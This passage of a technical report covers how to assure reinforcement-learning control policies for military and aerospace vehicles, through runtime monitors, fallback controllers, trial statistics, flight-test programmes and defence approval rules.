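Finally, a certificate covers the quantity in its formula, which may not be what the mission needs. In SymbolWorld, where the right target earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, a guaranteed average of 0.8 could mean that 10 percent of runs end at the wrong target. If a time-out scores zero, it could instead mean that 20 percent of runs time out. A guarantee that noise causes little loss can be even less useful, because a policy that ignores its observations loses nothing to observation noise, however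 badly it performs. The vehicle with k = 0 already showed this, and *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues, 2022) proves it for every such policy. The paper's method therefore first requires a return close to the best achievable, and only then searches for the most robust policy that meets this requirement. An approver can apply the same principle by asking for a guaranteed minimum performance instead of a maximum loss.

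A partial guarantee rules out some causes of failure. If the vehicle with k = 1 turns up 5 metres from its mark, engineers know that no combination of sensor errors up to 2 metres and pushes up to 1 metre can be responsible, so they can look for a larger error, a stronger push or a fault in the machine. Before deployment, they can spend less time testing small sensor errors and more testing decoys, worn motors and unfamiliar ground. Critics can reasonably argue that a proof with so many conditions creates false confidence, especially when developers choose ε because it is the largest value they can prove. The guarantee helps with diagnosis and testing only if ε comes from the noise specification and engineers have checked the model against the real machine.

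## Monitors and fallback controllers during operation

A certificate no longer applies when an error exceeds its noise budget or the machine stops matching the model. Aerospace engineers therefore often guard an unproven controller while it operates, an approach called *runtime assurance*. The learned policy proposes an action, and a separate *runtime monitor* checks whether it would keep the vehicle in a safe region. If not, a simpler *fallback controller* takes over. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers then have to verify only the monitor and the fallback, and do not have to repeat that work when they retrain the policy.

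### The switching rule

A vehicle can be within all its limits and already beyond rescue. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The safe region therefore contains only those states from which the fallback controller can keep the vehicle within its limits from then on. If the fallback brakes at b metres per second squared, a vehicle d metres from an obstacle may approach it at no more than

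v = √(2bd)

At every check, the monitor goes through the same steps:

1. It reads the estimated state and the policy's proposed action.
2. It predicts the state at the next check if the vehicle carries out that action.
3. It determines whether the fallback could still keep the vehicle within its limits from there, either by consulting a region that engineers computed in advance or by simulating the fallback on board.
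4. If the fallback could, the monitor passes the action on unchanged. Otherwise it sends the fallback's action.
5. After a takeover, it returns control to the policy only when a release condition holds.

If the vehicle starts in the safe region and the model is accurate, this rule keeps it there whatever action the policy proposes, because every accepted action leads to a state from which the fallback still works.

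The monitor needs a safety margin because sensor readings can be wrong and brakes take time to slow a vehicle. Suppose a ground vehicle is driving towards a ditch at constant speed. The monitor checks the distance twice a second, and each reading may be off by half a metre. The brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, then slow the vehicle by 1 metre per second every second.

| Distance needed for | At 2 m/s | At 4 m/s |
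|---|---|---|
| Travel until the next check | 1.0 m | 2.0 m |
| Travel until the brakes respond | 0.6 m | 1.2 m |
| Braking | 2.0 m | 8.0 m |
| Sensor error | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| Total | 4.1 m | 11.7 m |

At 2 metres per second, the monitor should let the vehicle continue only if the ditch appears to be at least 4.1 metres away. Ignoring the delay and the sensor error would give a threshold of 3 metres, and the vehicle could end up 1.1 metres past the edge. Even the 4.1-metre threshold is too short on mud that halves the braking force, where the vehicle could overshoot by 2 metres. These figures have to come from the noise specification, which must cover the fallback as well as the policy.

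The fallback also needs to take over while the actuators can still supply the force it requires. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the monitor overrides the policy when it predicts that an angle will exceed a threshold. This threshold is below the angle at which the fallback would need more force than the actuators can supply.

Step 5 matters because a monitor that returns control immediately can switch back and forth many times a second, which wears out actuators. Engineers can require the fallback to finish its manoeuvre first, or require a person to reset the system. They can also replace the switch with a filter, which changes the proposed action only as much as safety requires.

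### Ground collision avoidance

The best-established precedent, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), supervises human pilots. The US Air Force began installing it on F-16s in 2014. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take in a recovery manoeuvre. If that path, with a buffer, meets the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

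In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor radioed the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

DefenceTalk quotes an Air Force engineer who counted 34 crashes between 1992 and 2004 in which F-16s under control flew into terrain, with 24 deaths. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated web page, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, and The EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s. The counts probably differ because the pages date from different times. The laboratory also states that the system can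 prevent 98 percent of such crashes, but this figure describes capability, not a measured fall in the accident rate.

The design requirements listed by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues put "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off and lose its protection. To find out when an intervention would feel necessary, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Under the resulting rule, an automatic recovery is justified if waiting another 1.5 seconds would have been too late.

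Auto GCAS guards against one simple hazard, using a well-understood manoeuvre and detailed terrain maps. A monitor for a learned policy operating on the ground among moving obstacles would have none of these advantages.

### Recent tests in aircraft and spacecraft

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a more gradual method on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, in September 2024. Their system, Guardrails, blends two commands:

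command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command, with λ = exp(−βh)

Here h is the remaining safety margin, and β sets how sharply control shifts to the fallback as h shrinks. With β = 1, the fallback's share is 5 percent at h = 3, 37 percent at h = 1 and 100 percent when no margin is left. The fallback manoeuvre was a level turn of 180 degrees.

Over five flights and 14 planned tests, a pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and acceleration. Guardrails kept the aircraft inside its altitude and position limits every time. The measured acceleration briefly exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g, because the model oversimplified how the aircraft responded to commands. Singletary and colleagues suggest a larger margin or a better model. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft also bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the fallback. The tests are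 good evidence that such a check can work on a full-sized jet, but weaker evidence that it would work with a learned policy, since a network might push against the limits in ways a pilot would not.

A fallback controller took over from a learned policy on the International Space Station on 27 May 2025. In the APIARY experiment, Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) used the policy to fly Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot propelled by fans, through eight manoeuvres in about seven minutes. During the first docking attempt, the position error exceeded a preset threshold, and the software automatically switched to the robot's standard controller, which held it in place. A human operator then started a second attempt with the learned policy, and this attempt succeeded. The switch worked as intended, but this was one event, and the available data did not reveal why the first attempt failed.

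*LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a learned controller that turns InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite. Tests could last at most 15 minutes. A separate module, the Safety Cage, runs in parallel and compares the satellite's measurements with fixed limits, including a rotation speed of 20 degrees per second on any axis. If the satellite exceeds a limit, the module disables the controller, sends no further commands to the actuators and waits for an operator to reset it. Sending no commands is a good fallback here because the solar panels supply enough power even while the satellite tumbles.

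The first version of the policy was trained without a limit on rotation speed, so it might have triggered the Safety Cage during an ordinary large turn. Djebko and colleagues therefore trained it further with a penalty for rotating faster than 10 degrees per second, half the monitor's limit. This is sensible for any policy that will operate under a monitor. The new version settled within 1 degree of its target in all seven repeated manoeuvres. The satellite's standard controller did so in three of seven, although the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026) treats that figure as context rather than a fair comparison. Because all seven of the policy's manoeuvres succeeded, they do not show how well the Safety Cage handles a policy that goes wrong.

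Other projects have also combined learned controllers with runtime assurance. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) describes this combination on drones standing in for inspection spacecraft. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) covers an autopilot for aircraft in formation and derives the monitor's limits from the same kind of hazard analysis that engineers applied to the delivery drone.

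### Detecting unfamiliar or inconsistent inputs

The switching rule relies on a correct estimate of the state, so the monitor also has to check its own inputs. The simplest checks, for missing signals and impossible values, catch a dead sensor but not a plausible false reading. On the InnoCube satellite, the measured speed of one wheel jumped by about 185 revolutions per minute while the satellite's orientation did not change. If that wheel had been close to its speed limit, a check of the raw reading would have shut down a healthy controller.

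A monitor can detect such a jump by comparing each reading with a Kalman filter's prediction, using the filter's estimate of uncertainty to judge the gap. For the drifting vehicle with the noisy position sensor, the gap between reading and prediction normally has a standard deviation of 2.56 metres. A monitor that raises an alarm at three standard deviations, or 7.7 metres, would detect a sudden 10-metre sensor error on the first faulty reading about 82 percent of the time.

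A slow drift is much harder to detect. If the sensor error grows by 0.1 metres at each step, the filter follows it, and the average gap settles at only about 0.26 metres. After 100 steps the sensor is off by 10 metres, although no single gap looks unusual. Averaging the gaps over many steps would help, but comparing the readings with those from a different kind of sensor is more reliable. A second satellite-navigation receiver is a poor choice because the same jamming or false signal can affect both.

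For camera images and other complex inputs, engineers can train a model to estimate whether the situation resembles the policy's training. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, tested such a monitor with a learned policy that steered a small satellite. The satellite had to point a sensor within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. The monitor, BetterNet, uses the activity inside the policy's network to predict whether the satellite will meet both requirements. It also gives an outlier score, which should rise when the situation differs from the simulations used to build the monitor.

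On flight data, the predicted performance began to fall after about 900 seconds. At about 1,250 seconds, the satellite stopped meeting its pointing requirement because it was turning away from the Sun. Almost six minutes of warning would be valuable, but this was a single episode, and engineers can calculate the Sun's position in advance without a neural network. The outlier score correctly stayed low throughout because the situation resembled the simulations. The flight therefore did not test whether the score would rise for a jammed or falsified input, which is the case that matters most in military use.

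### The false-alarm problem

A monitor that is right 99 percent of the time when nothing is wrong may sound accurate, but it checks very often. With one check per second, a ten-minute flight has 600 checks. If false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰ = 99.8 percent

and the average flight has six. To keep the chance below 5 percent, the false-alarm rate p must satisfy

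1 − (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰ < 0.05

so p can be at most about 0.0085 percent, or one false alarm in 11,700 checks.

Raising the threshold to reach that rate makes real faults easier to miss. For the vehicle's position sensor, the three-standard-deviation threshold produces a false alarm in 0.27 percent of checks and at least one in about 80 percent of ten-minute flights. Meeting the 5 percent target requires raising the threshold from 7.7 metres to about 10.1, which lowers the chance of detecting the 10-metre jump at the first reading from 82 to 49 percent.

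Another option is to require two alarms in a row. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per check, this reduces the share of ten-minute flights with a false takeover from 99.8 to about 6 percent. But it delays every justified takeover by a second, which at 2 metres per second adds 2 metres to the distance needed before the ditch. It also helps little if false alarms tend to occur on consecutive checks.

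Even if only 5 percent of flights trigger a false alarm, most alarms may be false. If a real fault occurs in one flight out of 1,000, operators will see about 50 flights with false alarms for each flight with a real fault, and they may soon start to ignore the monitor. The harm from a false alarm depends on what the fallback does. On InnoCube, a false alarm means losing one experiment, while an unnecessary emergency manoeuvre by an aircraft in formation could cause a collision.

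### Objections and replies

**The monitor may use the same corrupted sensor as the policy.** If the distance reading in the ditch example is 5 metres too high, the monitor will approve every action until the vehicle is in the ditch. False data can also make a safety system cause the accident. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues describe how a navigation failure could lead Auto GCAS to roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system must therefore not act when a subsystem it depends on has failed. This rule prevents a harmful intervention but leaves the aircraft unprotected.

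A better solution is to give the monitor its own source of information. Ancel (2024) describes NASA drone tests in which the runtime assurance software ran independently of the unassured autopilot, but separate software is not enough if both programs use the same false position. Chapin and colleagues suspect a fault in the Astrobee robot's estimate of its own position. The standard controller, which served as the fallback, also relies on that estimate, so if they are right, it held the robot in place using the same system that had just failed.

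**A safe vehicle can still fail its mission.** The satellite that turned away from the Sun protected its sensor but lost its target. A policy can also fail without coming near a safety limit, as when the SymbolWorld agents went to the wrong target. Engineers can reduce the first problem with a fallback that can finish the mission, even if less well. The second problem calls for a separate check on the mission itself, such as confirming a target with another sensor before any irreversible step.

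**There may be no safe fallback.** A ground vehicle can usually stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, and circling is safe only where there is room. In a military operation, a stationary vehicle may be in more danger than a moving one. Safety limits can also conflict. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace. In that case, a system that deals with the most urgent danger first may avoid the ground but leave the airspace.

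The monitor can often avoid such situations by intervening earlier, while a safe way out remains. This shrinks the area in which the policy may operate, sometimes so much that the mission becomes impossible. If no fallback is acceptable anywhere on the route, runtime assurance cannot make the policy safe, and any argument for using the policy has to be based on its own reliability.

**A human may lack the time or the context to take over.** In the modified F-16s that DARPA (2026) uses to test AI pilots, a trained person on board is alert, already watching, and can take control with a switch. An operator who supervises several vehicles from a distance may first have to work out which vehicle triggered the alarm and why. If this takes five seconds, the vehicle approaching the ditch at 2 metres per second travels another 10 metres, so the alarm must come 14.1 metres from the edge instead of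 4.1. Earlier alarms require predictions further ahead, which are less certain and cause more false alarms.

*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses simulated flights to predict safety violations early enough for a test pilot to abort a manoeuvre. The approach is promising where a few seconds' warning is enough and the simulator resembles the aircraft. It cannot help an unconscious pilot or an operator whose radio link has failed. Astrobee docked successfully during a loss of signal, when people on the ground probably could not have stepped in.

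Human judgement is more useful after an automatic fallback has brought the vehicle to a safe state. Once the immediate danger had passed, the operators of InnoCube and Astrobee had time to look at the data before deciding whether to continue. A person should make that decision if the vehicle can wait safely, but the fallback has to work without human input when there are only seconds to act.

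## Field trials and the decision to approve

A monitor and a fallback limit the damage when a policy fails, but somebody still has to decide whether the policy fails rarely enough for its mission. The evidence comes from trials, usually first in a simulator, then on real hardware, and finally in the field. Each step has more realistic conditions and fewer trials than the one before.

### From simulator to field

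In a simulator, testers know the exact state and can repeat any disturbance at any moment. Raz, Ezra and Williams (2021), in *Test and Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Via Robustness Testing and Explainable AI*, tested a PPO policy that guides a simulated high-speed vehicle through an emergency descent from 30 kilometres to level flight at 3 kilometres. After 500,000 training episodes, the policy succeeded every time only when the starting altitude varied by no more than 5 percent. When the testers added random errors of up to 4 degrees to its steering commands, they found a failure after 1,000 trials. Moderate pushes in the first 20 seconds had no effect, but the policy could not recover from a push between 25 and 30 seconds. Flight tests would probably have missed that five-second window, because finding it requires repeating the same descent with a push at many different moments.

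A simulator contains only the errors that programmers put into it. Tests on real hardware add delays, worn parts and sensor faults that nobody thought of. Engineers who ran the vehicle from the earlier examples on rollers would soon notice that its gearbox moves it 2.3 times as far as commanded. The X-62A's brief breach of its acceleration limit and the false jump in InnoCube's wheel speed were surprises of this kind.

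Field testing allows far fewer trials than simulation. The InnoCube comparison, for example, used seven manoeuvres per controller. Testers also cannot know the true state exactly, because they have to measure it with imperfect instruments.

Field trials add real terrain, weather, radio traffic and operators, but testers lose control over the noise. They cannot produce fog when they need it, and safety rules keep them from testing in many of the conditions that matter. *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) explains that the US aviation regulator strictly limits where and when uncrewed aircraft may fly. Failures are also harder to diagnose in the field, as Astrobee's first docking attempt showed. The opponent is a friendly team, which may not have the equipment or ideas of a real enemy.

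Testers can connect the stages by writing down what the simulator predicts before each hardware or field trial. If the prediction is badly wrong, the thousands of successes in that simulator lose most of their value as evidence. A correct prediction is weaker evidence, because the simulator may leave out a rare condition that doesn't occur in the trials. If that condition occurs in 1 percent of missions and always causes failure, there is a 61 percent chance that it won't occur in fifty field trials. In that case, the simulator would appear accurate and the policy perfect.

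### How many trials are enough

If a policy fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the p that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With no failures in 300 trials, the bound is 1 percent. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. The policy's actual failure rate may be much lower than the bound. The bound means only that a policy with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of completing all the trials without a failure.

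For the emergency descent, "100 percent success" means 50 successes in 50 simulated descents, the number Raz and colleagues used for each count. By the formula, that result supports only the claim that the failure rate is no more than about 6 percent.

A single failure doesn't have to end the test, but it raises the number of trials needed:

| Failures observed | 95% upper bound | Trials needed to support 1% |
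|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 299 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 473 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 628 |

Testers have to set the number of trials and the permitted failures in advance, or they could keep testing until the results look good. Permitting no failures requires the fewest trials but rejects many good policies. If the requirement is a failure rate of at most 1 percent, a policy that fails once in 200 missions has half the permitted rate, yet it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. With 628 trials and two permitted failures, its chance of passing rises to 39 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of passing the 300-trial test, a policy would need a failure rate about one-sixtieth of the permitted rate.

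The trial count starts again whenever developers change the policy. Repeated submissions will also mislead an approver who sees only the version that passed. If developers submit ten versions that each fail in 1 percent of trials, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one gets through 300 trials without a failure.

Trials are often not independent. Suppose testers run 300 trials over ten days, 30 a day, and whether the policy fails depends entirely on that day's weather. They have observed only ten independent cases, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 26 percent instead of 1 percent.

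Whether a 1 percent failure rate is good enough depends partly on how many copies of the policy are in use. The US Air Force wants 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032 (Stassis, 2026, *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*). If each flew one mission a day, a 1 percent failure rate would mean five failures a day, while a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean one every 20 days.

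Testing a monitor separately can reduce the number of trials needed. If testers deliberately cause 29 failures and the monitor catches all of them, the 95 percent upper bound on its miss rate is about 10 percent. If the policy also completes 300 trials without failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 percent. Multiplying the two gives an upper bound on uncaught failures of about 1 in 1,000, with at least 90 percent confidence that both bounds hold. Testing the whole system directly would take about 3,000 trials. The shortcut is valid only if the staged failures resemble real ones and no single false reading can cause both the policy and the monitor to fail.

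### Trials cover only the noise they contain

The bound of 3/n applies only to missions that resemble the trials. Suppose a policy fails once in 1,000 missions when its signals are normal, but in 40 percent of missions under jamming. If the trials contain no jamming, the policy has a 74 percent chance of completing 300 of them without a failure, in which case the testers will report a bound of 1 percent. If a tenth of real missions involve jamming, the policy will fail in 4.1 percent of them overall.

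The obvious remedy is to run separate trials for each important condition. Supporting a failure rate below 1 percent in each of five conditions takes about 1,500 trials in total, or about 2,300 if the approver wants 95 percent confidence that all five bounds hold. That many field trials are expensive, but pooling the results would hide the condition in which the policy is weakest.

Running trials only under a rare condition can also reduce the number needed. If jamming affects one mission in 100, then 300 failure-free trials under jamming put an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000 on its contribution to the overall failure rate. Establishing the same bound with randomly chosen missions would take about 30,000 trials. The saving applies only to failures caused by jamming, and it disappears if an opponent jams every mission.

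Detecting rare wrong decisions also takes many trials. At 1 percent label noise, SymbolWorld had nine wrong-target failures in 10,000 episodes. A test of 300 episodes would have missed this type of failure about three times out of four.

The average failure rate is a poor guide to how a policy will perform against an adaptive opponent. If one of an opponent's 20 possible tactics always defeats the policy and the others never do, testers who choose tactics at random will measure a failure rate of 5 percent. A real opponent who discovers the successful tactic will use it every time, and the policy will always fail. The time a skilled team needs to find a weakness is therefore a more useful measure than how often the policy wins. The team should be able to study earlier runs and change its approach, as an enemy would.

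### What flight programmes have shown

The best-known tests used the X-62A VISTA. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, says its flights proved that an AI agent can fly a fighter in a dogfight. In May 2024 the aircraft flew under AI control with Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall in the front seat (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). By 2026, AI systems were routinely flying mock dogfights within visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*.

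These flights are good evidence that an agent can control a real fighter through fast manoeuvres. They are weaker evidence about how it handles noisy sensors, because earlier tests relied more heavily on simulated information about the target. The agent that won the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated contest held in 2020 before the flights, was trained with reinforcement learning, but DARPA's 2026 announcement does not name the method used in the aircraft.

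In April 2026 the X-62A moved on to live infrared data. Ryan (2026), in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, reports that an agent using an onboard sensor completed 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights. These flight tests are the most relevant to noise because the agent responded to data from an operational sensor, including any errors. A parallel programme evaluated safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their operators.

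If those 27 intercepts were all the attempts, they support a failure rate of no more than about 11 percent in similar conditions. At the same pace, 300 intercepts would take 89 flights, and 30,000 would take almost 9,000. Ryan gives no figures for the sensor's errors and does not mention clouds, decoys or lost tracks. The report also does not name the learning method, so it is not confirmed that these flights used reinforcement learning either.

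The modified F-16s that DARPA announced in July 2026 carry pilots who can take back control. The conversion leaves the jet's core software unchanged, which should make it easier to convert more aircraft and run more trials. In the announcement, DARPA calls the controlling software an AI agent but does not say how it learned. James Valpiani, then the DARPA programme manager, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI will work, and how far people can trust it, amid the "extreme fog and friction" of war. The next phase is meant to address those questions with several agents in realistic scenarios.

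Saab has flown its own agents on the Gripen E, a fighter already in operational use. According to Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*, published in November 2026, an agent controlled the aircraft in combat scenarios beyond visual range, where a pilot or agent depends on sensors and data links for information about the opponent. Errors in those sources therefore matter a great deal. The agents accumulate millions of simulated flight hours and learn from continuous evaluation of their actions against set objectives, which sounds like reinforcement learning, although Halldale does not use the term. The article says the ability was "validated under real flight conditions", but it does not give the number of flights, the success rate or the noise encountered, so it cannot be used to estimate a failure rate.

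Tests of uncrewed combat aircraft sped up in late 2026. The drones in the US Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme are meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. In November, Shield AI's Hivemind software flew several of them in formation and carried out tactics beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). Weeks later, a YFQ-42 fired a missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). A digital target gives off no heat and reflects no radar, so testers have to simulate any errors in detecting it.

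In early December, two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with crewed fighters. Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* calls it the aircraft's largest evaluation so far. Trevithick and Altman quote Lyndon Bartlett, an Air Force officer, who expects small steps like this one to build trust and wants to learn basic things, such as whether the radio works. They do not discuss noise tests or how the software learned. It is therefore unconfirmed whether these aircraft use reinforcement learning, and some of their software may use other methods.

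None of the accounts by DARPA, Ryan, Halldale, or Trevithick and Altman includes a degradation curve or a success rate under jamming or false signals, so outsiders cannot use these flights as evidence of robustness. Both may have been measured, but there is good reason to keep a degradation curve secret, because an opponent could learn from it how much interference would make the policy fail. The clearest cases of reinforcement learning on real hardware remain Astrobee and InnoCube, which had much simpler missions and no opponent.

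### Rules for approval

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The January 2023 version was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered a new version within 90 days and a review every year after that (CSIS, *Defining Autonomy*). The deadline fell in early September, so an approver needs to check whether a new version has replaced the 2023 text described here.

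The 2023 text requires testing to provide enough confidence that a system works in realistic environments against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Its definition of failure includes jamming, false signals, decoys and unexpected battlefield situations. AI must withstand deliberate attacks on it. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour and, after the first operational tests, check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features.

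Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Before fielding, the officials must verify that tests covered realistic conditions and possible enemy actions, and that somebody will monitor changes in the environment and the data. A substantial change in the algorithms, the mission, the environment or the expected countermeasures can require a new review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. The waiver clause does not cover the separate section on testing, so it does not allow anyone to skip the trials.

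The directive has important gaps for noise assurance. It sets no failure rate, noise budget or number of trials, though it makes officials responsible for developing test standards and minimum thresholds. It does not cover unarmed platforms, such as an unarmed version of the reconnaissance drone in the 2023 scenario, even though a false report from that drone could lead to a strike. Some supervised defensive weapons are exempt from the senior review but must still be tested.

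The directive also requires tests to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram AI with new data. Rapid updates help when an opponent changes tactics, but every new policy starts with no field trials. Developers cannot repeat 300 field trials in a few days, so approval of an urgent update will depend mostly on simulation and on a fallback that has not changed.

DoD Manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024, provides more detailed US guidance on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Testers should use it together with the directive, which specifies what the evidence must establish but not how to design the trials.

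Britain's counterpart is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936. The ministry calls its first part the principal policy framework for safe and responsible AI in the department. JSP 936 applies to AI generally, so it is broader than the US weapons directive. AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)* lists reliability among its five principles and mentions guidance on safety, security and assurance throughout a system's life. The ministry's earlier statement of the reliability principle calls for demonstrably reliable, robust and secure systems. For a learned policy, this can sensibly be read as requiring developers to demonstrate robustness in the conditions of use, including hostile ones. The second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, is not public.

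Civil aviation guidance is useful mainly for its careful treatment of operating conditions. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to define where and how a system will operate, and to show that their data represent those conditions. The paper covers supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves reinforcement learning to later guidance. In its 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes systems that finish learning before use from those that continue to learn in service. A military approver can adopt both ideas but must also consider an enemy who studies the aircraft between flights, which civil guidance does not treat as a normal operating condition. Guidance changes quickly, so developers should look for later versions.

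In October 2026, a congressional watchdog reported that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Outsiders also have little chance to check how the senior review works, because officials have repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through it (DefenseScoop, 2023, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*).

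### Field early or hold back?

CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues that the United States should start experimenting with autonomy now because "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". It believes that Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine and that American forces cannot match that pace by deliberating. It recommends that they gain experience in their own exercises and analyse each system's failures afterwards.

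The case for approving an imperfect policy is strongest when the alternative is also unreliable. CSIS points out that most remotely controlled drones become useless when jamming or terrain cuts their link to the operator. If the link fails in 30 percent of missions and a learned policy would fail in 10 percent, waiting for a better policy means accepting the higher failure rate in the meantime. This comparison is fair only if both failures do similar harm, and a drone that continues to the wrong target is a worse failure than one that loses its link and falls into a field.

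Early use can also produce more evidence than a test programme, and it exposes the policy to real noise. Twenty vehicles that each complete one mission a day for 50 days provide 1,000 missions. If none fails and the missions are independent, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 0.3 percent.

But CSIS overstates Russia's progress. It writes that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems, though it acknowledges earlier in the same paper that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on board a platform and that Russia has come closest. Russia may still be learning faster, but the paper does not establish that Russian systems work reliably under noise.

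One argument for holding back approval is that a clean record in the first months may only mean that the enemy has not yet found the policy's weakness, or is waiting to exploit it in a more important battle. All copies of a policy also share the same weakness, so a deception that works against one may work against a whole fleet of 500. A deception is less likely to fool every human pilot, because pilots differ in training and judgement.

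A unit may also learn less from field missions than expected. It will notice a crashed vehicle, but may never learn that the vehicle reported the wrong building as empty. If nobody checks the outcome, the mission will be recorded as a success and make the policy look safer.

Pressure to move quickly can weaken the checks that limited fielding depends on. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo intended to reform the Pentagon's lengthy approval processes for counter-drone weapons. Shorter procedures could remove useless paperwork, but approvers would have to make sure that the trials remain. The Air Force ordered its first production batches of uncrewed combat aircraft before Emerald Flag. That is defensible because it plans to field them only towards the end of the decade, but a serious weakness would now be more expensive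 to fix.

People also disagree about who should be accountable. According to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the June 2026 memorandum makes the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, responsible for the use of AI. Putting commanders in charge makes sense because they know the mission and bear the consequences. But they are also under pressure to deploy, so the people who test a reinforcement learning policy should not report to the commanders who need it. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a fierce debate in Washington over whether existing safeguards are adequate.

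The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because CSIS proposes exercises and most reasons for holding back concern real operations. It is harder to decide whether to use a policy in operations before trials have covered the expected noise. The best criterion is whether people can notice a failure and recover from it. A vehicle that relays radio messages and stops when it cannot determine what to do is a reasonable candidate for early fielding if stopping does not endanger anyone. A policy whose mistake could kill someone should not be fielded until trials have covered that noise, even if its average success rate is higher.

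### What an approver should ask for

The approver should receive the evidence in a form that makes weaknesses easy to find. The right-hand column lists reasons to send a submission back.

| Evidence to request | Send it back if |
|---|---|
| Tolerable failure rates per mission, set before testing, for each type of failure | One success rate combines time-outs, crashes and wrong targets |
| A noise specification based on field records and an estimate of the opponent's abilities | The limits were chosen to match what the policy can already handle |
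| Degradation curves that continue beyond the expected noise | They show only average reward |
| Worst-case tests by people outside the development team, with the amount of searching stated | The team used only random noise or a single search method |
| Results for at least one realistic kind of noise absent from training | All the test noise came from the training simulator |
| Any certificate, with its noise budget next to the specified noise | The budget is smaller than the sensor's known errors |
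| Simulator predictions written down before each hardware or field trial | Developers adjusted the simulator to fit the results and made no new predictions |
| A log of every trial, including aborted ones, with the date, place, noise and policy version | The failure bound combines different versions or treats repeated runs in the same weather as independent |
| Exercises against a team that can study earlier runs and change tactics | The opposing team followed a script |
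| Tests of the monitor and fallback with the false readings used on the policy | They depend on the same sensor and have no second source |
| A record identifying the exact software, including any compression | The network in the vehicle differs from the one in the trials |

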